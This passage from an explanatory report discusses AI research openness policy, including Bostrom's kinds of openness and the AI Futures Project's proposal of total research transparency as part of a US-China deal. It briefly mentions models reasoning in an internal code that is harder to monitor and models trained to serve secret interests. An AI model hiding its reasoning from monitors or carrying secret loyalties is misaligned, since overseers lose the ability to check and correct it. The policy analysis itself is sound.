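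A merged project would also make fewer independent attempts. If its managers chose one approach to safety and that approach was wrong, no rival would be working on another. The partners would lose outside critics with the knowledge and motive to expose their mistakes. A thief would need to break into only one organisation, though that organisation could spend more on security than any lab could alone.

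The group that controlled the project might also gain enormous power, and its customers would have no other supplier. Government supervision could restrain the managers, but then officials would hold some of that power. A merger looks most useful if its members are far ahead of everyone else and outsiders can check how they use the lead. Otherwise, sharing safety results is probably better, because it brings some of the benefits without making one organisation responsible for everything.

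### Bostrom's distinction between kinds of openness

In his 2017 paper on openness, Bostrom distinguished publishing methods from being open about safety techniques, capabilities, and a lab's goals and plans. He expected open science and open code to speed up AI development in the near term, because they let more people use and build on existing knowledge. He didn't think this was clearly bad, since people alive today would get the benefits sooner.

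Bostrom's main worry, that close competitors would fall behind if they paused for safety, applies mostly to the period just before very advanced AI. But open methods would also make it harder for one small group to monopolise the technology. He was more favourable to openness about safety techniques and about what developers intend to do. These points support sharing safety results more widely than training methods, and suggest that the best policy on methods may change as AI becomes more capable.

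### Total research transparency

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed publishing almost all AI research as part of an arms-control deal between the United States and China. Under its "Plan A", both countries would regulate frontier AI so that neither had to fear the other racing ahead. Cotra calls total research transparency the "beating heart" of the plan, because governments and the public would use it to learn which practices to ban.

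The public would see nearly all code, designs and experimental results as soon as the researchers did. Companies would still own their data centres, but anyone could buy computing time in them and run experiments on the latest models. The parameters of finished models and some of the training data and settings would stay hidden from everyone, including the companies' own researchers.

Limiting outgoing information to about one megabyte a second would make the parameters harder to steal. At that rate, copying a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter would still take only about 12 days, so the plan also includes a public record of everything that leaves.

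The AI Futures Project compared this with three alternatives. Under filtered transparency, researchers and auditors would work inside a guarded site. Approved reports could leave it, finished models could move to the data centres that serve customers, and researchers could come and go. Under algorithmic security, staff would have to stay on the site and could not communicate with anyone outside. The third alternative is to ban large-scale AI research, which would leave no new methods from that work to hide.

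| Proposal | Rough estimate of the share of methods that would leak |
|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% |

The AI Futures Project calls the estimates very rough and says its staff are not security experts. The first figure is below 100% because some knowledge is hard to pass on even if nobody hides it. A short description can be enough for an outsider to copy a new architecture, but not a huge private dataset. Filtered transparency leaks nearly half because researchers go home remembering what they learned.

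The AI Futures Project expects that sharing methods would remove the incentive to race for them. Its example is models that reason in an internal code instead of English, which may be more capable but harder to monitor. Today each company has a reason to investigate such models in case a rival does so first. Under total transparency, a company would see any rival's attempt and could use the results.

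Gan's model of complete publication supports the same idea, but the discoverer would still have a brief head start. Companies could also move their effort to whatever stays private, such as large datasets. They might then duplicate each other's data collection instead of experiments.

Plan A relies both on weaker incentives and on direct limits that the two governments would place on algorithmic progress. Most improvement would come from using more compute. Without those limits, labs might respond to openness by building on each other's methods faster than before.

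Transparency would also make the limits easier to enforce. Cotra argues that regulators' rules could be less precise, because researchers at competing companies could spot a violation of a rule's purpose as it happened. Outsiders could also check whether a company had trained its models to serve somebody's secret interests.

### Objections to publishing nearly everything

Publication would help a covert project that ignored the agreement. Suppose lawful labs do ten units of research a year and a hidden project does one. With λ at 0.5, as in the earlier examples, the hidden project would discover methods about 80% faster if it could use 67% of the lawful labs' work, as under total transparency, instead of 14%, as under algorithmic security. Lawful research would have to fall by about four-fifths under total transparency before the hidden project learned no more from it than from unrestricted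 research under algorithmic security.

A hidden project would still have fewer chips, and some methods are useless without many of them. But publication could be dangerous if it revealed a method that made powerful AI possible on modest hardware. It could also let people improve open-weight models already in circulation. Governments could tighten the rules afterwards, but they couldn't make a published method secret again.

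The AI Futures Project accepts that covert projects would benefit from shared research. It thinks bad regulation is the greater danger, since officials who see only selected information must depend on experts employed by the companies they regulate. Someone who thinks a covert project could catch up quickly would prefer one of the more secretive alternatives.

Leading companies would almost certainly resist. Their methods are among their most valuable property, and publishing them would help competitors most where the leader's advantage comes from ideas rather than chips. The US government would also have to give up much of its lead over China. Cotra supports total transparency in principle but expects a more limited arrangement based on outside auditors.

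Openness could also make some safety research worse. A company that couldn't hide embarrassing results might avoid tests likely to show its models misbehaving, and choose research that looked responsible but revealed little. The AI Futures Project calls this "safety theater" and thinks it would be less of a problem if only auditors and other companies saw the results. Letting outsiders run their own tests would help, because they could do the experiments the company avoided.

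The agreement to limit progress might also collapse after several years, but the published research would remain available. Every developer would then start the new race with nearly the same methods. None would have a long private lead that gave it time for safety work, and those with the most chips could use everyone's discoveries at once.
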